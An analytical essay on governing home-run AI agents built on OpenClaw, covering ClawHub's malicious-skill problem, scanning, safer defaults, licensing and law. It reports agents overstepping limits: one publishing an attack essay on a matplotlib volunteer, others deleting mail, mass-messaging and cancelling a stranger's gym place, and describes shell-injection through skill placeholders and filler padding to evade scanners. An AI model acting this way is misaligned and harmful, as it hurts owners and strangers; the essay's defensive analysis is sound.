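Open-source maintainers can refuse any change to their project, a power that the drafters of the DIYbio codes lacked. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, OpenClaw's maintainers say that some contributors used automated systems to open hundreds of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) at once. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, values contributions that come with a transcript of the person's conversation with the agent and screenshots that prove somebody tested the change. He doesn't mind whether a human wrote the code, but he wants to know that the contributor "actually thought about this feature".

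Simpler signs of trustworthiness were easy to fake. OpenClaw had badges showing how many of a person's changes the project had accepted, and some people copied other contributors' pull requests to earn badges. A dishonest contributor could also get an agent to write a convincing transcript. Strict conditions would also put off people the project wants, since many of the first-time contributions it accepts come from non-developers with a specific problem to solve.

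Rules about code would not have prevented the attack on the matplotlib volunteer, which the agent published on its own blog. The rule in its personality file, not to be an asshole, was as vague as "Adopt safe practices" in the DIYbio codes. A project could adopt a more precise rule:

> An agent that contributes here may not publish anything about a named person, on this site or elsewhere, until a human has read and approved the exact text. Its software must record the text, the time and the approving account. The owner must show a maintainer this record within seven days of a request, or the project will block the agent's account.

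A maintainer can apply this rule by checking whether the owner has the record, without working out whether the agent acted alone. The matplotlib agent's owner denied having read the essay before publication, so would have broken the rule. An owner could forge a record or approve texts without reading them, but would then find it harder to blame the agent. The penalty is weak, since a blocked owner can open another account. The rule would mostly help with careless owners, who would know in advance that somebody might ask for the record.

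### Rules an agent can read

*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a project's rules in a file that agents can read, called an Agent Governance Manifest. Suppose a project's manifest labels any change to its login code as high-risk, so the change needs test results and a person's confirmation. A contributor's agent reads the manifest, gathers the test results and lists anything missing. The contributor confirms the submission, and a maintainer checks it and decides whether to accept the change.

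Gao and colleagues audited 50 projects on GitHub. Many had general rules for contributors or instruction files for agents, but none had a project-wide system that covered risk, evidence and responsibility together. In a trial with 15 reviewers, those using the manifest's materials identified the exact risk level of a change in 37 of 38 cases, compared with 15 of 37 without them. Another 15 people used agents to prepare 45 contributions, 41 of which passed a strict format check.

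The reviewers' result is less impressive because the materials were meant to state the risk level. The trial did not test whether a project with a manifest accepts fewer bad changes, and an agent can enter false information in a form. But a maintainer could reject an incomplete package without reading the code, which would save time when hundreds of packages arrive at once.

### Safer defaults

IMDA describes OpenClaw's default settings as permissive and advises owners to tighten them, but the least experienced owners are the least likely to do so. With strict defaults, owners have to turn on any extra access themselves. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that tighter limits on where agents could work drew complaints from users, but that looser limits could expose the project to security incidents.

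Requests for approval involve a similar trade-off. An owner whose agent asks for permission 20 times an hour will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. OpenClaw has introduced an "auto mode" that applies fixed rules first, reviews low-risk commands the rules don't cover, and keeps a human involved. It could reduce requests, but owners have to turn it on.

Other projects isolate the agent from the start. Willison noted that NanoClaw, a small rival to OpenClaw, runs everything in containers by default. A container is a walled-off part of the computer where a program can access only the files it needs. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw for OpenClaw* describes a package that adds enforceable privacy and security rules, though NVIDIA still calls it an early preview. IMDA recommends a dedicated device or a separate cloud server, warning that containers share parts of the operating system with the rest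 of the machine and that programs can sometimes escape from them.

Some of the best evidence for changing defaults comes from *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of mistakes by honest skill authors. It covers 48,682 skills that the researchers collected from ClawHub's public mirror in March. (Xiong and Zhang's figure for that month is lower because they counted differently.) Many skills contain a command with a blank that the agent fills in. A travel skill might need the name of a city, which the agent takes from a web page. An attacker can plant a hidden command where the city's name should be. The agent copies it into the line it sends to the shell, the program that runs typed commands, and the shell runs the hidden command before the skill has started.

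Li and colleagues tried such attacks with a live agent on 200 skills that their scanners had flagged. The hidden command ran in 48.5% of cases, but it reached a flaw in the skill in only 5.0%. In almost all the other cases where it ran, the agent's own shell ran it, so correcting the skills one by one would have prevented few of these attacks. Li and colleagues recommend that frameworks stop passing this kind of text through a shell. This would protect every owner who installs the update, including those who have never heard of prompt injection.

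### Rehearsals

Owners can also test an agent before trusting it. IMDA suggests asking it to "clean up the folder" and checking that it pauses, shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything. The owner should then refuse permission and see what the agent does. Owners can also ask for a file that the agent shouldn't be able to open. IMDA recommends such attempts because a restriction that appears in the settings may not work in practice.

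A shared test environment would allow more realistic rehearsals than Summer Yue's trial on a small inbox. The OpenClaw Foundation or a university could maintain a mailbox of 50,000 invented messages, some containing planted instructions, and publish how each new release performs on it. Tencent already offers a free testing tool, AI-Infra-Guard, but IMDA describes it as a way for organisations to assess their systems. Hobbyists would need a tool that runs with one click and explains the result in plain language.

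Such tests have to stay up to date. If developers tune an agent to pass a fixed set of tasks, a good score will be weaker evidence of how it handles a real mailbox. The test's operators could keep some messages secret and replace them regularly.

### What ClawHub changed

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that, at the start of 2026, publishers on ClawHub needed only one instruction file and an account more than a week old. By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. The attackers had inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones. OpenClaw's developers admitted they could not review submissions quickly enough, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026).

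That month OpenClaw began sending every skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many security companies' scanners. ClawHub packs the skill into a single file and computes its fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if the contents change. If VirusTotal doesn't recognise the fingerprint, it scans the whole package, and an AI model summarises what the skill does. ClawHub approves harmless skills automatically, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scans daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that this was "not a silver bullet", since a skill can mislead an agent in ordinary prose without containing a virus.

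On 1 June OpenClaw announced that each skill would have to pass a check before appearing in the registry. An AI agent now compares the results of three scanners with the skill's origin and history, and gives a verdict. Every skill also gets a Skill Card that shows who published it, what it can do and what the check found. In the autumn, Tencent contributed another scanner.

### Did malicious skills fall?

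Malicious skills became a much smaller share of the registry. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* gives the total number of skills covered by Koi Security's first count, and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) provides an independent count for April.

| Date in 2026 | Who checked | Skills checked | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
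| 1 February | Koi Security | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| 20 April | *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| 1 June | OpenClaw | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

The share fell mainly because the registry grew more than twentyfold. The number of malicious skills fell much less. The three checks also used different methods. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, a tool picked out 2,473 candidates and researchers reviewed them by hand. OpenClaw counted the skills its own system classified as malicious, which leaves out any it missed. The evidence that ClawHub eventually removes malicious skills is better. Of the 627 found in April, only 23 were still identifiable in the registry by 15 July. Two publishers were responsible for 88% of the 627.

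ClawHub blocks the skills it judges malicious, so owners are mostly at risk from the ones it misses. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills available for download between February and May. In one, the attackers added 22 megabytes of filler to a file, because many scanners skip very large files. Another security company exposed this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub had also passed a skill that used the same trick as more than 300 skills in the February campaign. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them. *MalSkills* (2026) also reports 262 previously unknown malicious skills in ClawHub and two other registries that already claimed to have security checks.

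Xiong and Zhang tested ClawHub's scanners against human judgement. Two reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which ones a person ought to check. Individual scanners had flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills the reviewers selected. The reviewers also thought that about a quarter of the skills no scanner had flagged needed checking. These figures do not mean that a quarter of the registry is dangerous, because the reviewers were looking for any serious concern, not just malice, and could only sample skills that had not changed since March.

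False alarms are also a problem. In June OpenClaw's system rated 25,504 skills, about 38% of the total, as suspicious. Owners who see warnings on more than one skill in three will soon ignore them. Other users provide little help, because 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. A better warning would name the specific risk, such as "this skill can send your files to another computer", and appear when the owner installs the skill.

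### Withdrawing a bad skill

Removing a skill from ClawHub doesn't remove it from machines where it is already installed, and copies may remain in other registries. Tencent, for example, built its own localised version of ClawHub's directory, according to Tech Newsday's *Tencent backs OpenClaw after scraping dispute with creator*. A publisher can also change what a skill does without editing the skill. One of the five skills that Unit 42 found posed as a financial adviser and fetched its recommendations from the publisher's website each time it ran. The publisher earned a commission on every recommendation and could change the recommendations at any time. A daily scan of the skill's files would not detect such a change.

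*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry of whole agents that deals with withdrawal more thoroughly. A publisher would submit a signed manifest stating what the agent can do, what permissions it needs and what other software it depends on. The registry would check the manifest and attach evidence, such as test results, to that exact version, so a good result would not carry over to the next version. A permanent log would record whether each agent was active, deprecated, retired or revoked, and searches would account for this status by default. Other sites that copied the registry would have to update their records within a set time.

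A digital signature shows that the holder of a key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the file is safe, because a criminal can sign malware. The evidence could tell users more if somebody runs good tests. Withdrawal can also cause damage. When a programmer removed a tiny package called left-pad from npm, a registry for the JavaScript language, thousands of other projects stopped working. Pautsch and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to revoke an agent. The first results from their prototype concern how well it finds suitable agents, not whether it makes them safer.

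ClawHub could borrow the revocation log without adopting the whole scheme. OpenClaw would compare each installed skill's fingerprint with the log and refuse to load any skill that ClawHub had revoked. This would also catch exact copies from other registries, though an attacker could evade the check by changing a single character in a skill. Owners would need a way to override a mistaken revocation, and the log should include the reason for each revocation.

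### Agents with a traceable owner

Nearly every listing on ClawHub names an owner, but only by account name. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own accounts and passwords, so that the owner can tell the agent's actions from other people's and cut off its access. The agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer had its own accounts, but the volunteer still did not know whom to contact.

Agents could instead carry something like a car's number plate. The owner would prove their identity to a registration service, which would issue the agent a public code and keep the owner's name private. A website could ask the service to pass on a complaint, and a court could order the service to reveal the owner. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure, and note that no central authority governs agents that meet on the open internet. Large websites would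 therefore have to give owners a reason to register. GitHub, for instance, could let a registered agent open ten pull requests at a time but limit an unregistered agent to one.

The scheme would not work against anyone who used a stolen identity or passed an agent off as a person. A thief could also steal its list of hobbyists, which is a serious risk given that Moltbook has already leaked its users' keys. The registration service should therefore keep only a name and a way to reach the owner, with no record of what the agent does. The scheme might still make careless owners take more care, because they would know that a complaint would reach them.

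### An advice service that could last

Agent builders already help each other informally. One OpenClaw maintainer got involved after hearing people ask questions in the community's voice chat. People have also sought help in person. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) reported that nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen in March 2026 to have its engineers install OpenClaw. Tencent extended the free installations to 17 Chinese cities, according to *Tencent Cloud becomes sponsor of OpenClaw AI community* (TechNode, 2026). But a company that rents out servers benefits when more people run agents, and nobody in a chat room is responsible for a wrong answer.

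A dedicated service would have to avoid the problems that closed Ask a Biosafety Expert. That service lacked funding and reportedly could not afford insurance, and its advisers couldn't see the workspaces they were giving advice about. The last problem is much easier to solve for software. An owner could run one command to export the agent's version, permissions, connected accounts and recent log, with passwords and private messages removed. An adviser could then recreate the set-up on an isolated machine and find the fault.

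Speed matters more than it did in biology because an agent can send hundreds of messages while its owner waits for a reply. The service should offer emergency instructions that owners can follow without an adviser, for unplugging the computer, cancelling the agent's keys from another device, and saving the logs before restarting. If an agent is still causing harm, a person should respond within an hour. Other questions could wait two working days.

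A rough calculation suggests that the service would be affordable. Suppose there are 500,000 running copies of OpenClaw and one owner in 1,000 asks for help each month. At half an hour each, those 500 questions would take 250 hours a month, or about two full-time advisers. Covering nights and holidays might require six. If each adviser cost $150,000 a year with overheads, the service would cost $900,000 a year, or $1.80 per copy. These numbers are guesses, and a bad skill could prompt a year's worth of questions in a day.

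The companies that earn money from home agents, such as model providers and hosting firms, could share the cost under contracts lasting several years. The service should be independent of them and of the OpenClaw Foundation, because many complaints would be about their products. It should also get an insurance quote before it opens. Paid staff who follow written procedures would probably be easier to insure than volunteers giving personal opinions. The service could limit its liability by giving advice without certifying that any agent is safe. It might also offer members liability insurance, as the rocketry association does.

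The same staff could collect reports of accidents, and of the near misses that public incident databases rarely contain. Software could fill in most of a report from the agent's log, and the service could remove names and publish a monthly summary. Staff should ask for a log extract or steps to reproduce the problem, since they would otherwise get more invented reports than they could handle. They would also have to tell people in advance what they would pass on to the police.

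### Lessons from reporting security flaws

OpenClaw's experience shows how easily a reporting system can become overloaded. It received 1,309 reports of security flaws between 10 January and 30 April 2026, about 12 a day. Its developers published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Another free software project, curl, stopped paying for reports in January after receiving too many that sounded technical but described nothing an attacker could use.

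The developers responded with a policy file, SECURITY.md, which explains what counts as a flaw. For example, a report that an agent can run commands is invalid because agents are meant to run commands. OpenClaw is also designed for one trusted person per agent, so if an owner adds an agent to a group chat and a stranger gives it orders, the developers consider this expected behavior.

The policy lets volunteers reject bad reports quickly, but it also lets the project decide which dangers are its responsibility. An owner can lose private files through a group chat whether or not the developers call it a bug. Rejected reports can still show that many people misunderstand a setting, so the developers should count these cases and use the results to choose safer defaults. An outside audit can provide a second opinion. The security firm Trail of Bits has completed one through an OpenAI initiative,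 but OpenAI also supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger.

Legal protection can encourage people to report flaws. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. Many companies also promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules. These protections depend on avoiding harm to others, and an agent may fail to do that. The Melbourne agent "tested" the flaw in the gym's booking software on a stranger, whereas a careful researcher would have used their own reservation.

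To encourage owners to report accidents, websites could promise not to ban a first-time offender who stops the agent, saves the log and tells the people affected within a day. Victims would still be free to seek compensation.

### Official advice

Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw, which IMDA published on 14 May 2026, is a good model because it names the software and gives instructions that people can follow. It draws on the experience of government technology and cyber security staff, and of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. IMDA tells individuals not to use OpenClaw for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. It advises them to run several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with access to everything, to keep agents off their main computers, and to choose skills from known publishers.

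Three of its main recommendations are isolation, least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires) and human approval for serious or irreversible actions. The table applies them to past incidents.

| Incident | Would isolation have helped? | Least privilege? | Human approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes email | No, it was working in the real inbox | Yes, if it could only read messages | Yes, if the software enforced it |
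| Agent sends 500 messages | No | Yes, if it could only write to its owner | Yes |
| Agent cancels a stranger's gym place | No | No, the booking software let anyone cancel | Yes, if the owner refused |
| Agent attacks a volunteer | No, it was already isolated | No, its job included blogging | Yes, if the owner read the essay |
| Malicious skill steals passwords | Yes, if the passwords were elsewhere | Yes, if it could not reach them | Only if the owner noticed the danger |

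Isolation and least privilege mostly protect the owner, while approval is the main protection for strangers. Advice that focuses on keeping the owner's data safe will therefore leave out some of the harm to strangers, which is what most justifies official involvement. Approval depends on owners being willing to read what they approve.

Parts of the guidance suit companies better than hobbyists. For example, IMDA recommends that a separate service hold the agent's passwords and insert them into each request, so that the agent never sees them. Few people could set this up at home, but an agent framework could include it. Nobody appears to have measured how many owners have read the guidance or changed a setting because of it.

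Thailand's cyber security team also passed on recommendations to run OpenClaw in a virtual machine, restrict its permissions and turn off remote access when it isn't needed. In March, China issued guidance, which IMDA lists among its references, for users, cloud providers and developers. The American standards agency NIST has an initiative on AI agents, but Ruan thinks such frameworks suit systems that one organisation controls better than agents whose owners act independently.

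Advice works best when it reaches people as they install the software. The crowd at Tencent's headquarters wanted OpenClaw on their laptops, but IMDA advises against installing it on a laptop that contains sensitive data. The engineers who had those laptops in front of them could have set up separate accounts or explained the risk, and some may have done so. An installer could do the same for people at home by prompting users to say what the agent is for and giving it only the access that job needs.

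Officials could keep in regular contact with the maintainers of the largest frameworks and the organisers of local meetups. The FBI got to know a few dozen labs, but hundreds of thousands of owners are too many for officials to get to know. National cyber security teams are better placed for this contact than police, since they deal with accidents and software flaws as well as crimes. A named contact there could warn the maintainers about a new attack, and the maintainers could show every owner a notice the same day.

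### Can volunteers carry the load?

Community biology's advice services and labs wore out their volunteers, and agent builders have far more work to do. Most of OpenClaw's maintainers have day jobs. In one month, they and their colleagues closed more than 700 disputes and other moderation issues on ClawHub. About 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the scanners had wrongly marked as suspicious. AI tools help with the sorting, but they also let outsiders produce reports and pull requests faster than anyone can check them.

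OpenClaw has resources that community labs never had. Its foundation employs full-time staff, Tencent pays for full-time maintainers who work on security and ClawHub, and NVIDIA and Microsoft contribute engineers' time. The maintainers also took part in a GitHub security training programme. The programme's funders include the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which once helped pay for the DIYbio codes and the biologists' advice service.

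More importantly, a handful of programmers can change a framework's default once for everyone who updates, whereas a community lab needed more trainers as it grew. Safer defaults in the few most popular frameworks could therefore protect most amateurs.

This approach relies heavily on a few projects and their sponsors. A bad update would reach owners just as quickly as a good one, and companies that profit from wider use may resist a default that makes agents less convenient. Most careless owners probably won't bother to switch frameworks or remove the restrictions, but someone who wants an agent for fraud has a good reason to do so.

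## Would licensing builders or controlling suppliers work better?

Controlling suppliers would probably prevent more harm than licensing everyone who builds an agent, because officials can supervise a few dozen companies far more easily than several hundred thousand homes. Supplier controls are weakest against someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer, as a determined fraudster would. Licences could still help if they covered only a few risky powers, such as spending money or writing to strangers. No government appears to require hobbyists to pass a test or get permission before running an agent at home, though they already have some legal duties.

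### The law that already applies

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force, but it mostly does not regulate private owners. Nannini, Smith and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the Act has no legal definition of an agent. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that the rules for AI systems and models also cover agents, though it calls its thinking about agents preliminary.

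Duties under the Act depend on a person's role. A provider develops an AI system and releases it or puts it into use under their own name, even free of charge, while a deployer uses one. Private individuals have no deployer duties when they use AI for a "purely personal non-professional activity" (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, including this year's amendments). This exempts a woman whose agent sorts her own email. But *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) warns that voluntary work for an association can fall outside the exemption, so she might become a deployer if she lets the agent answer mail for her running club.

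The personal exemption mentions only deployers, so people who publish an agent must rely on a different one. The Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or fall under its transparency rules. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, calls this exemption surprisingly limited. The transparency rules alone cover many agents, because providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. Lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act this year but left these rules on schedule, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). A hobbyist who gives away an agent that chats with strangers may therefore have to build in a notice that it is an AI.

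Much heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents do not automatically count as high-risk. However, the Commission's draft guidelines from May would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the accompanying material. A disclaimer would not be enough if the rest of the material suggested that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. In theory, an amateur who advertises a free agent as good for anything could have to produce the same documentation as a recruitment company. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and regulators have little reason to begin enforcement with hobbyists.

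California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, put their main duties on companies that develop the most powerful AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An amateur can use their models without having any duties under either law.

Privacy law comes closer to covering what people do at home. On 12 February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority formally warned against OpenClaw and similar agents, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a trojan horse*. The authority stressed that users and developers remain responsible under the EU's data protection law even when the software is open source, according to BABL AI's *Dutch Data Protection Authority Warns OpenClaw AI Agents Pose Major Cybersecurity*. That law exempts purely personal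 or household activity. But in 2003 the EU's top court held that the exemption did not protect a Swedish parish volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public website. The exemption probably wouldn't cover an agent's public essay about a stranger either.

### When the owner did not intend the harm

Criminal law mostly applies to people who mean to do wrong. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, the offender must also know that the access is unauthorised. Suppose an owner asks an agent for a cheaper insurance quote, and the agent breaks into an insurer's database to find one. The owner has a good defence because they wanted only a quote. That defence is weaker if the owner told the agent to use any means necessary, or saw what it was doing and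 let it continue.

An owner can also get into legal trouble when an agent does exactly what it was told. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent that entered customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Amazon argued that this broke the hacking law. If courts widely accept that argument, hobbyists could break the law by sending an agent to a website that forbids agents.

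Victims can sue over carelessness as well as malice. In a negligence case, they generally have to show that the owner failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a kind of loss the courts recognise. An owner who lets an untested agent message everyone in an address book may well have been careless. But few people would hire a lawyer over unwanted messages or a lost place in a gym class. The volunteer whom the matplotlib agent attacked had a more serious complaint, but the agent's owner was anonymous. Mehlman and colleagues describe similar problems with suing home biologists, who may be impossible to identify, live abroad or have too little money to pay damages.

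According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), no major jurisdiction had passed a law specifically on liability for what autonomous agents do as of mid-2026, and applying older rules had produced inconsistent results. China's highest court has since given some guidance. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that for software, a victim must show that the provider was at fault, but that developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as a system becomes more autonomous.

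The EU is also making suppliers more responsible. Its revised product liability rules bring strict liability for defective AI systems from late 2026, according to Smith's *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an online guide with the same title as the paper. Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove the defect and the damage but not carelessness. The rules exclude free software supplied outside commercial activity, so they cover a company that sells a product built on OpenClaw but not a hobbyist who gives away a skill.

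### Restrictions in 2026

China has gone furthest in restricting home-style agents, though its rules mainly apply to workplaces, platforms and device makers. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that in March, state agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received warnings not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Some had to report existing installations to their superiors for checks and possible removal. The Star's *China moves to curb OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network. An employer can enforce such a rule at the office, but not after the employee takes the phone home.

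Other people in China could still use OpenClaw. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that in the same month, Tencent launched a desktop version of OpenClaw, a one-click version for phones and an agent inside its WeChat app. Many people had found that setting up an agent on their own machine took too much time, skill and money. Packaged versions are easier for beginners and also give officials a company to deal with.

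China's cybersecurity standards body then drafted a guide to using OpenClaw-type agents, from installation to removal, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *China* records that the national emergency response team for computer networks followed with an advisory on 17 April.

On 8 May, three Chinese government bodies published the country's first policy framework for agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. In sensitive sectors, the framework may require agents to be filed with the authorities, tested and, if faulty, recalled. For entertainment and office work, it relies on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation, so an ordinary home assistant would probably get the lighter treatment. It also proposes exploring registration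 platforms for agents. Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that in June a national standard introduced "digital ID cards" for agents, partly to encourage companies to adopt agents.

A notice from the industry ministry on 6 November comes closest to licensing the agent itself. It applies to phones, tablets and wearable devices sold with an agent already installed. Manufacturers must test how the agent works with the device and assess the risk of fraud before the device can get its network permit, according to *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (每日经济新闻, 2026), a report in a Chinese business newspaper. Agents on these devices should also carry a unique identity code. *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, adds that the ministry wants app developers to declare whether agents may use their apps. A gym, for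 example, could then bar all agents from its app. The notice does not appear to cover someone who downloads OpenClaw onto a desktop computer.

### What a licence could cover

A licence could apply to the builder, the agent or a particular power. The amounts in the table are examples.

| What needs a licence | When the duty starts | Who checks | Cost to a beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a builder | Before running any agent | Examiners, once | Study, a fee and a wait, even for a harmless project |
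| The agent | Before use, and after each major change | A testing laboratory or public agency | Probably thousands of dollars, again and again |
| Spending money | Above $100 a month | The bank or card company | Nothing below the limit |
| Contacting strangers | Above 20 new people a day | Email, chat and social media companies | Nothing below the limit |
| Running unattended | After 24 hours without the owner's confirmation | The agent framework or the model company | One click a day |

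Licensing builders would treat someone whose agent compiles a morning news digest the same as someone whose agent trades shares. It would also be unclear who needs the licence when a family shares one agent.

Approving each agent works badly because agents change. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act assumes a system has clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer could edit its own personality file, so it could have been polite when inspected and rude a week later. The Chinese notice addresses this problem by requiring manufacturers to keep devices consistent with the approved version and report major changes. That is reasonable for a phone maker, but a hobbyist who tries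 out a new skill every evening would have to file a report each time.

Licensing particular powers fits the risk better. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects, because these determine which laws apply. The Chinese framework similarly separates decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone.

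According to Smith, Spain's data protection authority adopted a "rule of 2" for agents in February. In the version Meta published in 2025, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three abilities: handling text from untrusted sources, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating outside. This is sensible security advice but a poor way to decide who needs a licence. An assistant that reads incoming mail, opens its owner's files and sends replies has all three abilities, so nearly every useful home agent would need a licence. Limits on amounts would affect far fewer people.

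But licences for particular powers would miss some of the known incidents. Chris Boyd's agent sent 500 messages, most of them to him and his wife. A limit on recipients would have done little about those, though a limit on total messages would have helped. The Melbourne agent needed only one cancellation to take a stranger's gym place, and the matplotlib agent published only one essay. A licence for contacting strangers would have to cover publishing about named people, which a blog host can't easily check without reading every post. Licences for particular powers would work best against mass messaging, fraud and runaway spending.

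### An examination run by volunteers

People who want to go over the limits could take an examination run by volunteers, as amateur radio operators already do. Watching candidates operate a practice agent with a mailbox of invented messages would test them better than a written exam at home, which their own agents could answer. Candidates would have to set the practice agent's permissions, refuse a dangerous request and explain what to tell people affected by a mistake. Halfway through, the agent would start deleting mail, and candidates would have to use another device to stop it and save its log.

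The examination would not require a degree or a laboratory, so a capable 15-year-old could pass, and the scheme would avoid the worst feature of Germany's rules for home biologists. But there could be too many candidates for the volunteers to test. If each test takes half an hour, three examiners can test about 20 people in an evening. Testing 300,000 owners would take 15,000 sessions and 45,000 volunteer evenings. If only one owner in 20 wanted higher limits, testing them within a year would take 750 sessions, or about 60 a month. That is far more than the number of enthusiast gatherings the OpenClaw Foundation counted, so the scheme would need many more organisers, or examinations by video call.

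Nobody has tested whether such an examination would make owners more careful. Summer Yue, who works in AI safety, would surely have passed a written test, but her agent still started deleting her email. Practice in using a phone to stop an agent might have helped her more.

### What suppliers can see and stop

Companies that provide models, servers, payments and apps can restrict agents without inspecting anyone's home. They usually do this through terms of use that ban fraud, harassment and malware, and they can suspend customers who break those terms. Some also check identities. Since 2025, OpenAI has asked some business and developer customers for government ID before giving them access to certain models. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities.

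Model companies can see the most of an agent's work, and the EU already makes some use of this. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, while the code of practice for the most powerful models calls for extensive safeguards against it. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The code also calls for companies to assess how their models behave with tools, not only in conversation.

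The best-known restrictions on OpenClaw users had more to do with cost than safety. An agent that runs all night can cost a company far more than the user's monthly fee. In February 2026 Google cut off some subscribers who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its coding service, and said that a surge in unintended use was degrading the service for others. In April Anthropic stopped letting OpenClaw users draw on their flat-rate Claude subscriptions and told them to pay for what they used, saying it had not designed the subscriptions for such heavy use.

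These cases show that a model company can identify customers who use an outside framework and act against them quickly, but not that it would act as firmly when an agent harms a stranger and the customer keeps paying. Paying by use may give owners a reason to notice a runaway agent, but it also gives them a reason to switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. A company that restricts other people's frameworks may also gain customers for its own agent, so regulators should ask for the reason for a ban and give users a way to appeal.

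A government can quickly change what users can do by regulating a few suppliers. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps shortly before China's rules on humanlike AI services were due to take effect on 15 July. But such a rule would affect harmless and harmful users alike, and a company that fears a fine may remove more than the rule requires.

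Payment firms are better placed than model companies to limit an agent's spending. A bank already knows who its customer is, and it can issue the agent a separate card with a $100 limit. The card company will refuse any purchase that would exceed that limit, regardless of what the model does. Email companies can similarly cap the number of new recipients. Neither kind of company needs to read the agent's private notes or know that it is an agent.

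### One agent in three set-ups

Suppose an owner builds an agent to sell second-hand bicycles. It writes to possible buyers, lists the bicycles on a marketplace and takes deposits. After a week, it starts taking deposits for bicycles that don't exist, perhaps because it has misread a stock list or the owner told it to. The table shows who could stop the agent.

| Who could act | Hosted model | Open-weight model on a rented server | Same model at home |
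|---|---|---|---|
| Model's maker | Yes, by refusing requests or closing the account | No | No |
| Server company | Only if the owner rents a server for the framework | Yes, by shutting down the server | No |
| Email company | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the owner runs a mail server |
| Bank or payment firm | Yes | Yes | Yes, for ordinary payments |
| Marketplace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Police | If they can find the owner | If they can find the owner | If they can find the owner |

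In the first set-up, the framework runs on the owner's laptop and a company hosts the model. The company receives every message to a buyer and could notice that the agent is selling more bicycles than it has. But the company may well miss this, because a polite request for a deposit looks the same whether or not the bicycle exists. An owner can also spread the work over several model companies, as the matplotlib agent's owner did.

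If the owner moves to an open-weight model on a rented server, the model's maker can no longer intervene. The server company knows which account pays the bill and can shut the machine down after a complaint. It does not normally inspect what customers run, so it would probably learn about the bicycles from a buyer's complaint. If it shut the machine down, the owner could copy the files to another company's server the same afternoon.

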